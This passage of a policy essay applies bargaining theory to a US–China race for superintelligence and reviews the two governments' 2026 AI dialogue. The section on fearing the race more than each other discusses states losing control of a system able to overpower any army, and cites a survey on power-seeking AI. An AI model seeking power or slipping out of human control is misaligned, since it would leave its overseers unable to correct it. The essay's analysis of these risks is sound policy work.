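Sabotage could gain more time at a much higher risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a limited attack on data centres and chip factories with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. An attacker might accept some risk of nuclear retaliation if it could destroy enough to erase the lead. A non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because the attacker might expect a milder response. But the leader could rebuild, and the trailing state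 would then face the same choice again with a more hostile rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's AI programme. It also warns that both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win, because one did not know that the other had already compromised its systems.

China can also restrict supplies that the United States needs. It had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. That month its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Export restrictions are easy to reverse, which makes them useful in bargaining, but they also invite retaliation. New controls on rare earths would wreck the trade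 truce, according to the same article. The leader would probably also look for other suppliers, so export bans may delay it without changing who ends up ahead. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so cutting off that supply would do far more damage, but trying to could start a war.

Allies could supply chips, host data centres or threaten to retaliate together. Their effect on a deal depends on how long their support lasts. Suppose an ally raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent, so that it can secure 2.7 now. If the trailing state expects to lose the ally's help before next period, the leader can still credibly offer only 2.71, which leaves almost no room for a deal. If the alliance instead holds the leader's future chance of winning to 80 per cent, the leader can credibly offer 3.52. But the leader might offer the ally access to its AI to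 change sides, so the alliance has a commitment problem of its own. Alliances may also favour the leader. Katzke and Futerman think the United States, working with its allies, is uniquely placed to develop superintelligence, though China may be able to compete.

### Could both sides fear the race more than each other?

Both states might lose control of the systems they are racing to build. This risk is part of Katzke and Futerman's argument against Americans who favour a race. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be self-defeating.

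A rival that shared these beliefs would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, the state running it could lose control of a system able to overpower any army. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that only extremely rapid progress would give a state such an advantage, and that control is hardest when progress is that fast. Even a system that stayed under control would give the people in charge of it enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman think democratic checks would probably not survive this. This last danger may be a weak deterrent if the people deciding whether to race are the ones who would gain that power.

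They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Whether this is true depends on how much the states fear losing control. Suppose a pause leaves the leader with 6 of the 10 units. Breaking it would give the leader 9 if its AI stayed under control and nothing if it didn't. If the leader thinks the risk of losing control is above one in three, it does better by keeping the pause, even if nobody could punish it for a breach. At a risk of 10 per cent, breaking the pause is worth 8.1 units on average, so the leader has a reason to break it.

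Strong enough fear therefore solves the commitment problem, but only while it lasts. Safety research during the pause might reduce the risk, and the state with better AI could be the first to believe it had solved the safety problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that apparent success in making AI follow human goals could lead governments and companies to become complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made people too confident in deterrence. A trailing state might reasonably worry that the leader would stop being afraid when its lead was largest.

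A smaller shared risk helps in a different way, by making refusal more damaging. In the original example, a deal became possible once conflict destroyed more than about 17 per cent of the benefits. A risk of losing control would have the same effect if it raised the total expected loss from 10 per cent to more than 17, as long as breaking the deal later would bring the risk back. The commitment problem would remain, because the leader would still want better terms once it was stronger, but the trailing state would have too little to gain by refusing.

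*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mainly makes the case for this second effect, arguing that a race could end in defeat by the rival, in war, or in humanity losing control of AI. It cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That result concerns whether such systems will emerge, not whether people will lose control of them. According to the paper, China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence, and the United States should improve safety both alone and with others. These are reasons to prefer an unequal deal to a race, but they don't explain what would hold a dominant leader to its terms.

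The paper also suggests that advanced AI might help states monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments. That would address the commitment problem directly, but the trailing state would have to trust a technology that the leader probably understood better.

Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. The current American industry doesn't fit that description well, since companies can easily move chips from serving customers to research. If a rival could not detect such a change, both states might race even though both would rather stop.

 

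### A rich leader and a temporary lead

AI might make a leading state more willing to share. If it raised the benefits from 10 to 1,000, one per cent of the new total would be worth 10, as much as everything the two states could divide before. A leader with the other 990 might see little point in breaking its word to get the last 10. This argument holds only if each state values extra wealth less as it grows richer. A trailing state that cared about its share of the total would still compare its one per cent with the much larger share it might win by fighting.

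A leader that can share wealth at little cost has little to gain by breaking promises about money, so its generosity can solve the commitment problem for those promises. Generosity does less for promises about security, because the leader can make both countries richer but cannot make each stronger than the other.

A trailing state might also sign because it expects to catch up. Suppose the leader could break the deal and withhold all the benefits for two periods, but could not lock in its advantage by force. The trailing state would then catch up and restore a 60–40 split. If it received all of the current period's benefits before the breach, the deal would be worth about 3.92 to it, compared with 3.6 from fighting now.

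This reasoning fails if the leader can lock in its gains. In the last period of a temporary lead, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning could secure 8.1 by fighting. If its chance were about to fall back to 60 per cent, its rival could credibly offer it at most 6.76. As the declining state, the leader would then have reason to strike while it could. Expecting to catch up favours a deal mainly when the trailing state can survive the leader's period of greatest strength, for example because it has secure nuclear forces. The deal must also leave open the route by which the trailing state hopes to catch up.

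### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, after earlier contacts. After President Donald Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. The newsletter aisafetychina described this as a promise to end a two-year freeze on direct AI safety talks (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Economic officials from both countries discussed AI in New York on 20 September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). They considered sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

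Later that week, both governments published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". The official Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses almost the same words but calls the technology AI. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

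Most of the topics officials have mentioned are dangers the two states share. Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to the same article. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

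When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how it would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already publicly agreed to something narrower, that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)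 records.

The two governments had also scheduled a November exchange under the new dialogue. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session.

None of these measures contains a binding promise about the AI lead. The September texts include no limits on what either state may develop, no inspections and no penalty for a breach. The understanding on military decisions comes closest to a restriction, but it concerns how the two states use AI, and either could comply with it while pulling far ahead. China could accept all of this without giving up its own AI programme or its control over mineral exports, and the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The talks are therefore weak evidence about whether a trailing state would accept limits on its development.

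American officials have said openly that the competition will continue. Bessent said "We must stay ahead" and Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Public remarks do not show what either government would accept in private. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
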